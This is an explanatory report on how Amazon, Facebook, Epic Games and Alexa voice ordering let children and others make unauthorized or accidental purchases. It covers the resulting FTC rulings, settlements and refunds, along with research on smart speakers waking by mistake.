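Amazon argued that customers had not been injured, because it gave refunds freely. The FTC's analyst counted $86.6 million in charges that Amazon had billed without a password in the high-risk apps, and $10.1 million in refunds. But Coughenour wrote, in a passage quoted by the FTC, that Amazon's argument "conflates complaints with the total universe of injury", because many customers had probably never noticed a charge. This seems especially likely with Amazon, since a regular customer may not question one more small Amazon charge on a card statement.

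Customers who did notice a charge then faced Amazon's stated policy that in-app purchases were final and nonrefundable. Amazon made exceptions, but a customer who believed the policy had no reason to ask for one. Coughenour thought the policy had probably discouraged many people from seeking refunds. He also noted that 1,573 customers had asked for refunds and not received them, according to Carrier Management (2016).

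Coughenour also counted the time customers spent requesting refunds as an injury, so a more generous refund policy would have reduced the harm without removing it. Showing injury required only that customers were "injured by a practice for which they did not bargain", a phrase he took from an appeals court decision, *FTC v. Neovi*.

Amazon also called the FTC's estimate of the losses "fundamentally flawed" and argued that it could not support a finding of substantial injury. Coughenour agreed with some of the criticism, but he did not need an exact figure to find Amazon liable. Amazon had billed millions of dollars with no mechanism for consent, and thousands of customers had complained.

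### What "FREE" told a parent

Amazon next argued that customers could have avoided the charges. It said a reasonable customer would "identify and sidestep a potential injury" by turning on parental controls beforehand or asking for a refund afterwards.

Coughenour answered that most customers had not known in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and that it was unreasonable to expect them to look for charges in an app labeled "FREE". Amazon's documents supported him. Amazon acknowledged in a confidential marketing plan that in-app purchasing was not "a concept widely known by customers", and it knew that five of its customers' top searches for apps included the word "free". It also mentioned in another document "the disconnect" between the parent who owned the account and the child who used the app.

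The warnings were easy to miss. Until June 2013, the only one customers saw while downloading an app was near the bottom of a long description, in the same type as the rest, and they had to scroll down to reach it. The words "In-App Purchasing" were smaller than the other text on the screen. They linked to an explanation, but Amazon had not underlined them or changed their color to show this. Kelley Drye noted that the later password prompts also did not mention that one password could cover several charges.

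This part of the ruling depends on what customers knew between 2011 and 2014. A store could now reasonably argue that everyone knows free games offer in-app purchases, but it would still have to disclose any period after a customer enters a password when further purchases don't require it.

### The claimed benefit of a seamless experience

Finally, Amazon argued that customers "prefer a seamless, efficient mobile experience", which Coughenour took to mean that not requiring a password was itself a benefit. He was willing to assume that customers had this preference, but held that a streamlined experience was "not incompatible" with asking for consent. He wrote that a clear disclosure and request for consent at the start might even be more seamless than Amazon's "somewhat unpredictable password prompt formulas".

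The FTC's commissioners had argued over a similar question in the Apple case, and Coughenour's reasoning is closer to Ohlhausen's than to Wright's. (Wright was the only commissioner to vote against suing Amazon, as he had been in the Apple case.) Coughenour considered whether Amazon could have kept the convenience and still asked for permission, rather than comparing the unwanted charges with everything customers like about its store. If Amazon could have done both, convenience did not justify billing people who had not agreed.

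He gave no figures for what customers prefer, and said of seamlessness only that a clear request "could" work better. The best evidence for that claim is what the companies did next. Amazon's June 2014 prompt obtained consent with one question, and customers who disliked passwords could turn them off. By November 2016, Amazon, Apple and Google all required a password for in-app purchases unless customers had opted to buy without one, according to Associated Press' *Judge* (2016).

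The game developers set the prices, but Amazon ran the payment system, decided when to ask for a password and kept 30% of each sale, which would be $59.97 of the $199.90 in the example. Techdirt argued that the developers were just as culpable as Amazon. Kelley Drye interprets the decision to mean that a company can be liable for charges in other companies' apps if it knew or should have known about the problem, made money from it and did not act promptly.

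### No injunction and no lump sum

The FTC also wanted an injunction that would have put Amazon under government oversight for 20 years. Coughenour refused because he found that the June 2014 prompt had "clearly informed" customers, so there was no "cognizable danger" that Amazon would repeat the violation. The only remaining problem was charges of under $1 on first-generation Kindles, which Amazon had not sold since August 2012. He counted those charges toward the money Amazon owed but did not think they justified an injunction.

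Somewhat oddly, Apple has to follow the FTC's consent rules until at least 2034 even though it admitted nothing, while Amazon lost in court and is under no order about how to ask for consent.

The two sides then argued about money. The FTC needed to know what share of the $86.6 million in charges without a password had come from children acting without permission, and nobody had recorded that. Its analyst therefore looked at purchases for which Amazon did ask for a password. In 42.03% of these, the user failed to enter it correctly, according to The Hill's *Judge rules $26 million in damages too high for Amazon’s unfair billing* (2016). The FTC treated this as a reasonable estimate of how often a child would have made an unapproved purchase if there had been no prompt. Applying the rate and subtracting past refunds gives

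0.4203 × $86.6 million − $10.1 million ≈ $26.3 million

which is close to the $26.5 million that the FTC requested. Some press reports described the whole $86 million as unauthorized, but the FTC itself thought that less than half of it was.

The court blacked out these figures in the published order, but readers found they could reveal them by copying the hidden text into another document. The consumer group Public Citizen later asked the court to unseal the order and the evidence, and the parties released more of both, as described in the group's *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon*.

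Amazon objected that the 42% rate treated every failed password as a child's attempt to buy something. Coughenour agreed that many users could have forgotten the password, become distracted or changed their minds, and he found the rate too high. He still thought many of the failures came from children who would otherwise have completed a purchase. The method could also miss unauthorized charges, because it would count a purchase as approved if a parent typed the password at a child's request without knowing what it was for.

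Amazon refunded about 12% of the $86.6 million, which gives a rough lower estimate of the share that was unauthorized. If all the refunds were for unauthorized charges and every affected customer had claimed one, 12% would be the true share and Amazon would owe nothing more. But the court had already found that many customers never noticed their charges, so the true share was presumably higher.

In November 2016, Coughenour rejected the lump sum and ordered Amazon to notify customers and accept claims for a year, which meant he did not have to settle on a rate. Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents’ Permission* (2016) quotes his explanation that this "removes the uncertainty of the proper lump sum amount". He refused Amazon's request to pay in gift cards because the company would "undoubtedly recapture some of the profits that are at issue".

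Amazon appealed the finding that it was liable, and the FTC appealed the court's refusal to issue an injunction. The refund order was on hold until April 2017, when both sides agreed to drop their appeals.

### How much Amazon paid

Amazon began offering refunds in May 2017. According to the FTC, more than $70 million in charges from November 2011 to May 2016 may have been eligible. Customers were supposed to get an email from Amazon, and they could file claims online until May 28, 2018.

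Amazon would pay the full $70 million only if customers claimed for nearly every eligible charge, including any that parents had approved. That figure was closer to a maximum, while Apple's $32.5 million and Google's $19 million were minimums, so the amounts are not directly comparable. Davis+Gilbert's *Amazon, FTC Withdraw Appeal of Decision Holding Amazon Liable for Billing Parents* (2017) nevertheless said Amazon was required to refund $70 million, and called that significantly more than Apple or Google had to refund.

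Amazon's known payments are far smaller. In its annual report on refunds, the FTC (2018) put them at $3,672,665 between July 1, 2017 and June 30, 2018, about 5% of the $70 million and about a seventh of the lump sum the FTC had wanted.

The true total is somewhat higher, because this period leaves out the first few weeks of the program, when many people probably claimed soon after they got the email. But for the total to reach $26.5 million, Amazon would have had to pay almost $23 million before July 2017, more than six times what it paid in the following year, which seems unlikely. Even with the $10.1 million it had refunded earlier, the known payments come to less than $14 million.

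Few people respond when they have to apply for a refund. According to the same FTC report, the agency's claims processes generally draw 5% to 20% of potential claimants, whereas about 67% of people cash their checks when the FTC mails them to everyone on a company's customer list. The terms of the remedy therefore greatly affected how much a company had to pay. Apple's settlement set a minimum and required it to pay any shortfall to the FTC. Amazon had no minimum, so it kept whatever customers did not claim.

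Amazon's records showed which accounts it had billed and for how much, but not which purchases a parent had agreed to, because for years it had mostly not asked. It therefore could not use those records alone to repay every unauthorized charge, and in 2017 it had to ask parents about purchases their children might have made as long ago as 2011.

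## Facebook games and Fortnite: stored cards and one-press charges

On Facebook, a parent's card could be used for all later purchases after the parent had agreed to only one. A boy identified in court papers as I.B. used his mother's credit card, with her permission, to buy $20 of Facebook Credits, a currency for games on the site. Facebook kept the card details. According to Law360's *Facebook Calls Parent's Suit Over Game Credits Bogus*, the family alleged that nobody had told them this, and that the boy then ran up several hundred dollars in charges while thinking he was spending virtual money.

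His mother, Glynnis Bohannon, sued in 2012. The court's 2016 settlement order, which Consumer Federation of America (2019) and other groups attached to a letter to the FTC, put I.B.'s purchases at $610.40 and his refund at $603.00, although Truthdig's *Facebook Made a Lot of Money Tricking Children*, a reprint of an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Reveal, said Facebook never refunded any of the money. The order doesn't date the refund, so it may have come only after the family sued. A second boy, J.W., spent $1,268.90, of which $999.30 had still not been refunded.

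### How a stored card became a standing permission

Facebook stored a customer's card number after any purchase and disclosed this only in its terms of service, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Could Have Stopped Young Kids From Spending Millions on Games*. The company told children to buy things only with a parent's permission but didn't ask for evidence that they had it.

Bohannon had agreed to one $20 purchase, but Facebook's system allowed any number of charges, of any size, to the card until somebody removed it. Apple also allowed unlimited charges, but only within a 15-minute window.

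A Facebook employee who looked into refunds for "Angry Birds" found that the parents had a card on file "either from previous game spend or from advertising on FB". A parent who had once paid to promote a business on Facebook could therefore have been paying for a child's game without knowing it.

### What staff meant by "friendly fraud"

In January 2019, at Reveal's request, the court unsealed more than 100 pages of internal Facebook documents from the case. Facebook staff used "friendly fraud" in the same sense as Google did, and one of them, Danny Stein, contrasted it with "true fraud" in a February 2012 email.

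Stein was answering a question from Rovio, the Finnish company that makes "Angry Birds". The game had been on Facebook for about a week, and Rovio was seeing refunds of 5% to 10% of the credits players spent. Facebook found that friendly fraud accounted for about 93% of the refunds. In nearly all of these cases, Stein wrote, the parent knew the child was playing but assumed that buying anything would require a password, as on an iPhone.

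Over half of the adults mentioned the child's age, and the average was about five, according to The Next Web's *Facebook memos show reluctance to prevent 5-year-olds from making accidental purchases* (2019). Reveal's article wrongly gave five as the average age of everyone who played the game on Facebook, but the figure covers only refund cases.

Stein also argued that the problem was hard to fix because a child's purchase on a parent's account "looks like a good transaction", so a statistical model that blocked such purchases would "most likely block good TPV" (total payment volume). This is a fair point about models that try to guess who is holding the device, but a weaker argument against asking that person to prove their identity.

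Facebook often refused to refund these charges, although its staff called them unauthorized. In one scripted reply, Facebook told parents it could not give a refund because the person responsible was "someone in your household" or someone they knew. In 2013, two employees discussed a girl, listed as 15, who had spent $6,545 in 17 days. One called her a "whale", casino slang for a big spender, and they agreed not to refund her.

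An outline from November 2011 for educating game developers included the topic of friendly fraud and "why you shouldn't try to block it". It also suggested that developers offer unhappy customers virtual items instead of money, and noted that virtual goods "bear no cost". The outline only listed proposed topics that staff still had to write up, so it is better evidence of what Facebook's payments staff thought than of what they told developers. The remark about cost helps explain their attitude, because a game that gives a child virtual coins loses almost nothing even if the parent later gets the money back, whereas a shop that sends a television to someone using a stolen card loses the television.

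### What Facebook counted as "good" revenue

In 2011, a Facebook analyst measured how much of minors' spending the company had to give back. The analyst separated accounts that staff had tagged as possibly belonging to someone too young for Facebook from untagged accounts with a stated age of 13 to 17.

| Accounts | Total spent | "Good" revenue | Refunds | Chargebacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,447 tagged as possibly underage | $755,000 | $460,000 | $40,000 | $255,000 (34%) |
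| 84,030 untagged, stated age 13 to 17 | $3.6 million | $3.2 million | $88,000 | $335,000 (9%) |

For comparison, GamesBeat's *Facebook admitted defrauding kids and parents of thousands of dollars* cites an industry group that puts the average chargeback rate at 0.5%.

Spending on the untagged accounts counted as "good" if nobody had got the money back. That included purchases that parents never noticed, and at one point only about half of users were receiving emailed receipts. It also included purchases for which Facebook had refused a refund. The analyst was reassured that 88% of the spending was "good", and apparently took this as support for Facebook's policy on refusing refunds. The judge in the Amazon case later rejected a similar argument.

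The analyst acknowledged that the study also left out any child who used an adult's account. It therefore excluded the kind of purchase that Facebook found in "Angry Birds" a year later.

### The six-digit test

In the fall of 2011, Facebook risk analyst Tara Stewart tested asking minors in selected games for the first six digits of the stored card number before they could spend more than $75 in one transaction. The Daily Beast reported that chargebacks and refund demands came to 27.8% in the group that had to enter the digits and 39.9% in a control group that could still buy with one click.

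That is a drop of about 30%, even though the check was weak. The first six digits identify the bank and type of card, so many cards share them, and a child needs to see them only once. As with Amazon's $20 rule, a child could also avoid the check by making several smaller purchases. The check didn't stop a teenager who had the card but no permission to use it, which may be one reason more than a quarter of the purchases still led to a dispute or refund demand.

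What the check cost in legitimate sales is much less clear. Stewart wrote that it had "blocked a fair amount of users from purchasing in the test apps", but some of those users were presumably children without permission, whom it was meant to block. The dispute rates don't settle the matter either. Suppose that the percentages refer to purchases and that each group would have made 1,000 of them without the check:

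- If the check stopped only purchases that would have led to a dispute or refund demand, it had to stop about 168 to produce the result, because (399 − 168) ÷ (1,000 − 168) ≈ 27.8%.
- If it also stopped 100 purchases that nobody would have disputed, it had to stop about 206 of the others, because (399 − 206) ÷ (1,000 − 306) ≈ 27.8%.

The same drop could therefore have cost Facebook no legitimate sales or a lot of them. To find out, Facebook could have asked a sample of the parents whose accounts were blocked whether they had approved the purchase.

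Bill Richardson, Facebook's director of risk and payment operations, confirmed in a 2014 deposition that the company never rolled out the check. *Facebook accused of allowing 'friendly fraud' to profit and intentionally mislead kids* (2019), an Associated Press report published by Firstpost, said management rejected the idea because it might discourage other users from spending. The Daily Beast, however, said the released documents did not give a reason.

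The documents do show that staff worried about losing sales. However, Stein's remark about blocking "good TPV", which people usually quote as proof, comes from an email about risk models written months after the test. The email doesn't mention card digits, although the Consumer Federation of America's letter cites it for the claim that asking for them would have cut into revenue. Lost revenue is the most likely explanation, but nobody has produced a record of the decision.

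### Facebook's defense and the 2016 settlement

Facebook argued in court that minors could not accept the benefits of a contract without meeting its obligations, and that the children had received and used what they paid for. It also said Bohannon had no right to cancel the contract on her son's behalf.

The court rejected the argument about used goods in October 2012. Under California law, a minor can cancel a contract and get the money back even after using what was bought. *Refunds for Minors, Parents, and Guardians for Purchases of Facebook Credits*, a summary of the case, quotes the court's statement that anyone who provides a minor with goods and services "does so at her own risk".

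Unlike the protection in the FTC's app-store cases, this rule lets a minor cancel even if the screen was clear and a parent was nearby. But it works only after the charge, and an adult who pressed the wrong button can't use it.

In 2015 the judge, Beth Labson Freeman, let the case go ahead as a class action to change Facebook's practices. She did not allow the children to seek refunds as a group, because the amounts would vary from case to case, Fortune (2015) reported. Under the settlement she approved in May 2016, Facebook had to follow California's law on minors when it handled refunds. It also had to let users indicate on the refund form that a minor had made the purchase, and have trained staff handle those requests in a separate queue. I.B. and J.W. received $5,000 each.

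For three years, the settlement required Facebook to tell minors, in their receipts and payment terms, that they needed a parent's consent or involvement. Facebook did not have to ask for a parent's approval before charging a card. The class consisted of users who were minors "according to Facebook's own records", so a five-year-old playing on a grandparent's account was not in it.

When the documents came out, Facebook said it routinely examined its practices and pointed to the new terms and refund staff from 2016. It did not explain in that statement why it had rejected the proposed checks.

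### Fortnite's saved cards

Epic Games' Fortnite is free to play in its basic version and has more than 400 million registered users. Players use a card to buy a currency called V-Bucks, then spend it on items such as costumes and dance moves. In December 2022, the FTC alleged that both steps led to unwanted charges.

The first step had the same fault as Facebook's system. Epic saved the card by default, so a child could then buy more V-Bucks by pressing a button. One parent who had approved a single purchase for an 11-year-old found another $140 in charges within eight days. Another complained that a 10-year-old had bought almost $500 of V-Bucks.

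Epic's fraud consultant recommended asking for the CVV, the security code printed on the card, because this "prevents kids from using mom's credit card without her permission". Epic eventually began asking for it, but by then it had billed account holders for millions of V-Bucks transactions. It also added a small checkbox for a "one-time payment", but according to Meyer, it still saved the card of anyone who missed the box.

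### One-press purchases by players of any age

At the second step, anyone could buy something by accident, including adults spending their own money. On phones, Epic put the preview button very close to the purchase button. On a PlayStation, players previewed some items with the cross button and bought them with the square button, but for other items the two were reversed. One player wrote that they had "fat-fingered" the square button when they only wanted to rotate a costume. Others reported purchases while the game was waking from sleep mode or showing a loading screen.

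In each case Epic deducted the V-Bucks immediately, without asking the player to confirm. A password or CVV check when the player bought the V-Bucks would not have prevented these mistakes, because the player was authorized and had bought the currency knowingly. The mistakes are also harder to trace than a child's spending spree, because the card statement shows only the earlier purchase of V-Bucks, which the account holder approved.

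Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Its employees repeatedly suggested fixes, and one described the lack of a confirmation screen as "a bit of a dark UX [user experience] pattern", meaning a design that steers people into choices they did not mean to make. According to the FTC, Epic rejected a confirmation screen partly because it would reduce "impulse purchases". Buyers do intend impulse purchases, if only for a moment, and Epic was entitled to want them, but without a confirmation screen it couldn't distinguish them from accidental button presses.

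Purchases were hard to undo. Epic refused refunds for some items, and for others it put the refund request option under "Settings", at the end of a long path through the app. The designer of that path reported that "not a single player found this option" in the latest round of testing. When he asked whether to make it easier to find, a superior told him that "it is perfect where it is at".

Epic settled, so no court has tested these allegations. Saving cards was also common. A reader commenting on the FTC's account of the case asked whether any company had ever erased a credit card after a purchase, and blamed parents who left their details in the game after the first mistake. Parents who knew about the saved card could have removed it, but Epic had saved it without asking.

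### The $245 million settlement

Epic agreed to pay $245 million, and the FTC made the order final in March 2023. (Press reports often give $520 million, which includes a separate $275 million settlement over children's privacy.)

The order bars Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent. This goes beyond the wording of a prompt, which was the main issue with Apple. A player who hits "buy" while reaching for "preview" has not consented to the charge, so the layout of the buttons now matters legally as well. MCV's *The FTC has ordered Epic Games to pay $245 million to consumers* reported that Epic had changed Fortnite and two of its other games to make purchases clearer and slower.

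The FTC has paid refunds in two large rounds:

- In December 2024, it sent 629,344 payments worth more than $72 million, or about $114 each.
- In June 2025, it sent 969,173 payments worth more than $126 million, or about $130 each.

Quartz put total refunds at $198 million, which leaves about $47 million of the settlement. Pocket Tactics' *Fortnite rolls out refunds worth $126 million, and you could be next* (2025) reports that the FTC reopened claims until July 9, 2025, and that further payments were expected in 2026 after those claims were reviewed, according to the claims website.

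The money went to players who had lost V-Bucks on items they did not want and to people with unauthorized card charges. According to Meyer, the FTC emailed more than 37 million people about refunds. If nobody was paid twice, the two rounds of payments reached about 4% of them. That rate is low, but about 30 times the claim rate in Apple's class action. Epic had also agreed to pay a fixed sum, so unlike Amazon, it did not save money when customers failed to claim refunds.

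### Punishing people who dispute a charge

Customers who could not get a refund from Epic could still ask their bank for a chargeback. The FTC alleged that Epic then locked their accounts, which cut off everything they had bought, including items not in dispute. Facebook had made a milder threat, warning customers that if they disputed charges with their bank, the account "may become limited and will lose certain functionality".

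Someone with $300 of costumes in Fortnite would be foolish to risk losing them by disputing a $20 charge, even one that was clearly a mistake. The threat therefore reduces chargebacks but not unwanted purchases, and chargebacks are one of the main ways people find out that a design is faulty. Facebook's staff learned of the problem from chargebacks in 2011, according to Truthdig's *Facebook Is Still Letting Kids Get Duped*, another reprint from Reveal. The same article says the FTC regards a chargeback rate above 2% as a red flag for deception.

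The threat of a locked account can lower a game's chargeback rate without reducing unauthorized purchases. Suppose that 1,000 of a game's 10,000 purchases are unauthorized and that account holders would normally dispute 200 of them, a chargeback rate of 2%. If the threat deters 150 of those disputes, the rate falls to 0.5%, which is about average for a business, even though a tenth of the purchases are still unauthorized.

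A platform's overall chargeback rate can also be low while some of its games have high rates. In 2019, Facebook allowed a game's chargeback rate to reach 5% before it would consider penalizing the developer. It told Reveal that its overall rate for in-app payments was well below 1%, and that it followed up with individual developers whose rates got too high. A game with a 5% rate that accounts for 2% of all payments adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

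Companies have reason to resist some chargebacks, because each one costs them fees and some customers dispute purchases they made deliberately and have already enjoyed. But a game company can take back the disputed item and leave the rest of the account alone, which removes the profit from false claims without deterring people with real ones. The FTC's order now bars Epic from locking customers out of their accounts for disputing unauthorized charges.

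Epic knew about the problem even without chargebacks, from a million complaints and its own employees' warnings. Banks, card networks and regulators could have forced it to act sooner, but they don't see the complaints a company receives. Locking accounts over chargebacks mainly kept the evidence from them.

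## Alexa and the Dash Button: orders without a screen

Amazon released its first Echo speaker in 2014. The early models had no screen, and customers could buy things by talking to Alexa, the company's voice assistant. Alexa stated the product and price, and the customer said "yes" to approve the purchase. Epic could assume that somebody was holding the controller, but a speaker in a living room picks up children, visitors and the television as well as the account holder, and Amazon's software has to determine which of these sounds are instructions.

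### A dollhouse in Dallas

Six-year-old Brooke Neitzel spent Christmas night of 2016 playing with her family's new Echo Dot, a small Echo speaker. A KidKraft dollhouse and four pounds of cookies then arrived at the family's home in Dallas, although neither parent had ordered them. The dollhouse reportedly cost between $150 and $170. Her mother, Megan, learned of the order when Amazon notified her that it had shipped, Guthrie wrote on the technology site Digital Trends. According to NBC DFW's *6-Year-Old Orders Dollhouse, Cookies on Amazon Echo*, she immediately tried to cancel, but Amazon replied that it was too late, and the goods arrived hours later.

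There are at least three versions of what Brooke said. She told the station she had asked Alexa to "please order me a dollhouse and some cookies". CNN (2017) quoted the request in the family's Amazon app as "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" Her mother, describing the app's transcript to NBC DFW, gave the last part as "order me a dollhouse".

In early 2017, the fact-checking site Snopes tried variations of the "get me a dollhouse" request on two Alexa devices, and none led to an offer to buy one. Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa then gave a price and asked for a yes or no, one item at a time. A video of the family's log also appeared to show Alexa answering the request with "Sorry, I couldn't find the answer to your question".

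Snopes had good reason to doubt most newspapers' wording. But Amazon did ship an order, and both Brooke's account and her mother's include the word "order". The purchase may have come from a different exchange that evening. If Alexa worked as Amazon described, somebody also said "yes" to the dollhouse and again to the cookies. A six-year-old who has just asked for a dollhouse would probably agree if a voice asked whether she wanted to buy one. Quartz's *Amazon’s Alexa heard her name and tried to order up a ton* (2017) called it unclear whether Brooke had agreed.

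Neitzel could have returned the dollhouse but gave it away, and the family ate some of the cookies, so the account holder bore the cost more or less by choice. She also set a four-digit code for future orders.

### The broadcast in San Diego

On January 5, 2017, the San Diego station CW6 covered the story on its morning news. The presenter, Jim Patton, remarked, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Viewers then told the station that their own Echos had tried to order dollhouses. Patton was describing a past order, but "ordered me a" sounds almost the same as "order me a," and it came right after the device's name.

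The story grew as it spread. The Register's headline, *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'*, presented the remark as a command, though the article quoted Patton correctly and mentioned only attempted orders. Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo’s Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*, repeated the station's claim that some Echos had placed orders. A few days later, Pullen (2017), in *How to Stop the Amazon Echo From Buying Stuff*, wrote that dollhouse sales had "mysteriously surged" on Amazon, but gave no sales figures.

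Patton gave a more modest account in The Verge's *Amazon’s Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017). He said he had seen one other email himself and had been told of more, along with calls to the news desk, but he did not think any of the devices had completed a purchase. Amazon told Quartz that it was "nearly impossible to voice shop by accident", because the customer had to answer "yes" before an order went through. Quartz then corrected its article to say that Echos may have woken up in San Diego but had not successfully ordered dollhouses. Snopes looked for a viewer who had received one and found nobody.

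Amazon had an interest in saying this, but its explanation fits the other evidence. A few Echos in San Diego probably began an order, but there is no documented case of a completed one. An order could have gone through, because the television was still on while Alexa waited for an answer. However, a household that received a $170 dollhouse because of the morning news would have had good reason to call the station.

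Broadcasts had set off devices before. In March 2016, *Listening To NPR Drives The Amazon Echo Insane* (Brueck, 2016) reported that the word "Alexa" on National Public Radio had activated listeners' Echos. According to The Register, people blamed a 2014 Microsoft Xbox television advertisement, in which an actor demonstrated voice commands, for switching on consoles and launching a game.

### The steps of a voice order

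A spoken order goes through six steps before Amazon charges anyone, and each can fail in its own way.

1. **Wake word.** A small program on the speaker listens for a chosen word, such as "Alexa". Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took apart the software of a first-generation Echo and found that it scores each sound between 0 and 1. Above 0.57, the light comes on and the Echo starts sending audio to Amazon. While music is playing, 0.43 is enough. A lower threshold means that the device misses fewer real commands but responds to more sounds that only resemble one.
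2. **Cloud check.** Since May 2017, a more powerful program on Amazon's servers has checked the recording for the wake word too, and stopped the audio if it finds none. This catches many mistakes, but it would not have helped in San Diego, where Patton really did say "Alexa".
3. **Speech recognition.** The servers turn the rest of the recording into text and work out what the speaker wants. This is presumably where "dollhouse" became "Bauhaus".
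4. **Product choice.** In 2017, according to Pullen, Alexa drew on the account's previous purchases and on products available through Amazon Prime. That works well for a toothpaste the customer has bought before. "A dollhouse" leaves the brand, size and price open, and Amazon's software chose one that cost at least $150.
5. **Confirmation.** In the script in Amazon's *Design the Product Recommendation*, a guide for developers, Alexa describes the product, gives the total and asks, "Would you like to buy it?" The customer answers "Yes", and Alexa replies, "Order placed."
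6. **Charge.** Amazon bills the account's default payment method and ships to its default address.

The confirmation step is better than much of what Apple and Google offered in 2012, because the customer hears the product and the price before agreeing. It still falls short of the FTC's definition of express, informed consent, because Alexa does not state which account it will charge, and a "yes" does not show that the speaker is the account holder. The disclosure also reaches only the people in the room, so if a parent is upstairs, the child hears the price and the parent does not.

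The spoken confirmation explains why the two episodes ended differently. A broadcast can supply a wake word and something that sounds like an order, but it would also have to produce a "yes" at the right moment to finish the purchase. The confirmation was therefore a reasonable defense against the television but a poor one against a six-year-old who wanted a dollhouse, since a child can answer a question.

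### How often speakers wake by mistake

Two research teams measured accidental activation at about the same time, both by playing recorded speech to speakers and watching for the light.

For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of Netflix shows to seven smart speakers, twice in the US and twice in the UK. A camera recorded each time a speaker lit up, and the team discarded cases in which the subtitles contained the wake word. The abstract gives a figure of 0.95 mistaken activations per hour. According to the team's project summary, that figure is for one device, Google's Home Mini, during one show, *The West Wing*, so it is not a typical rate. Across all 12 shows, the worst devices averaged 0.40 per hour.

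Even 0.40 mistaken activations per hour is probably too high for a household that hears each show once. The worst device, a speaker running Microsoft's Cortana, had 54 distinct mistakes in 134 hours of shows, or 0.40 per hour. But the team played the shows twice and counted a mistake once whether it occurred in one round or both. The device therefore activated by mistake 54 to 108 times in 268 hours, or 0.20 to 0.40 times per hour. When the researchers replayed dialogue that had caused a mistake, the speakers usually did not activate again.

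Schönherr and colleagues played 13 samples of English audio, each 24 hours long, from television shows, newscasts and collections of recorded speech. They played everything twice, then replayed each suspected trigger ten times to confirm that it could set off the speaker.

| Wake word | Confirmed false triggers in 312 hours | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" (Microsoft) | 197 | 1.6 hours |
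| "Alexa" (Amazon) | 99 | 3.2 hours |
| "Computer" (Amazon) | 77 | 4.1 hours |
| "Amazon" (Amazon) | 57 | 5.5 hours |
| "Echo" (Amazon) | 43 | 7.3 hours |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 16 | 19.5 hours |
| "Hey Siri" (Apple) | 8 | 39 hours |

Many of the accidental triggers were near-rhymes of the wake words, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A car horn in *The Simpsons* also set off Alexa.

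The studies' results differ sharply for some devices. Dubois and colleagues counted 51 mistaken activations of Apple's HomePod in 134 hours, while Schönherr and colleagues counted only 8 in 312 hours. The studies used different shows, software and counting rules. Schönherr's team excluded words related to the wake word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa", while Dubois's team excluded only exact matches. Both studies are good evidence that speakers regularly wake by mistake, but neither gives a reliable rate for a particular brand.

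Both also leave out what happened in San Diego, because an Echo that responds to a presenter saying "Alexa" has recognized its wake word correctly. Schönherr and colleagues counted such cases separately. In 96 hours of newscasts, "Amazon" came up 62 times, 49 of them about the company and 13 about fires in the rainforest. The speaker set to that word had only 12 false triggers in the same newscasts. When a device's wake word is a common name, real mentions on the news could be a larger problem than false triggers.

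The cloud check removes many of the false triggers. The servers accepted about half of those the speaker had accepted, though the share varied by wake word and was only 8 of 197 for Cortana. Dubois and colleagues found that speakers sent audio to the cloud in almost every case, which is consistent with the servers rejecting many triggers, because an Echo has to upload a second or two of sound before the servers can reject it.

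More recent figures are harder to interpret. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tested a filter for mistaken activations on 3,667 recorded interactions with a commercial voice assistant. Human reviewers had labeled 1,309 of them, or 36%, as unintentional. That share may not reflect ordinary use, because a company may well include extra mistakes in a test set in order to study them. The paper does show that researchers still thought the problem worth solving nine years after the dollhouse incident.

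None of these studies measured purchases. A speaker that wakes by mistake 0.2 to 0.4 times per hour of television would do so 365 to 730 times a year in a home where the television is on for five hours a day. If even one in a hundred of those activations led to an order, Amazon's customers would be receiving many parcels they hadn't meant to order. The later steps evidently stop nearly all accidental activations from becoming orders, though nobody outside Amazon knows how many get through.

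### What each control prevents

The simplest control is to turn off voice ordering, which prevents every kind of mistaken voice purchase, but Amazon left that to the customer. Hackett blamed the San Diego episode on Amazon's decision to enable voice purchasing by default on a device that could not tell one person from another. Neitzel had not yet changed her settings when Brooke placed the order. She later told a reporter that changing them took "about five seconds".

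A customer can instead set a four-digit code, which Alexa asks for before placing an order. The code works well against broadcasts, because a television presenter is very unlikely to say the right four digits. It is weaker inside the home, because the customer has to say it aloud, whereas a parent typing a password on a tablet can turn the screen away. A child who hears a parent place one order can learn the code.

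An older iDownloadBlog guide describes a setting, on by default, that reduced this risk. After a customer had given the code once, Alexa could recognize their voice and skip the code in future. Parents no longer had to say the code in front of their child, but Alexa was then relying on a voice match instead of the code.

Amazon also lets account holders restrict ordering to recognized voices. This would have stopped Brooke unless someone had added her voice to the list. Schönherr and colleagues caution that voice profiles are meant for personalization and that a similar voice or a recording can fool them. The profiles also don't help when Alexa mistakes the account holder's own conversation for an order.

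According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, the restriction does not cover Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, Alexa skills (add-on apps) or Amazon Pay transactions. The free returns that Amazon promised Snopes were for physical products. Neither protection therefore covers a film that a child buys by voice, even though digital goods were the main source of trouble in Amazon's app store.

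Amazon has a control, invisible to customers, that is meant to stop broadcasts from triggering its devices. Schönherr and colleagues found that an Echo stores about 50 audio fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, and ignores sounds that match. Amazon's servers check a larger set. If someone says "Alexa" on live television, Amazon can detect a sudden peak of identical recordings and tell the devices to stop. That should work well for a national broadcast, but a handful of homes watching local news in San Diego might not produce much of a peak.

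The remaining controls come after the purchase. A notice helps only if the customer can still cancel, and Neitzel's order had already shipped by the time she got hers. Faster delivery, which customers generally want, shortens the time to cancel. Free returns refund the purchase, but somebody still has to notice the parcel, repack it and send it back.

### Alexa+ and purchases made later

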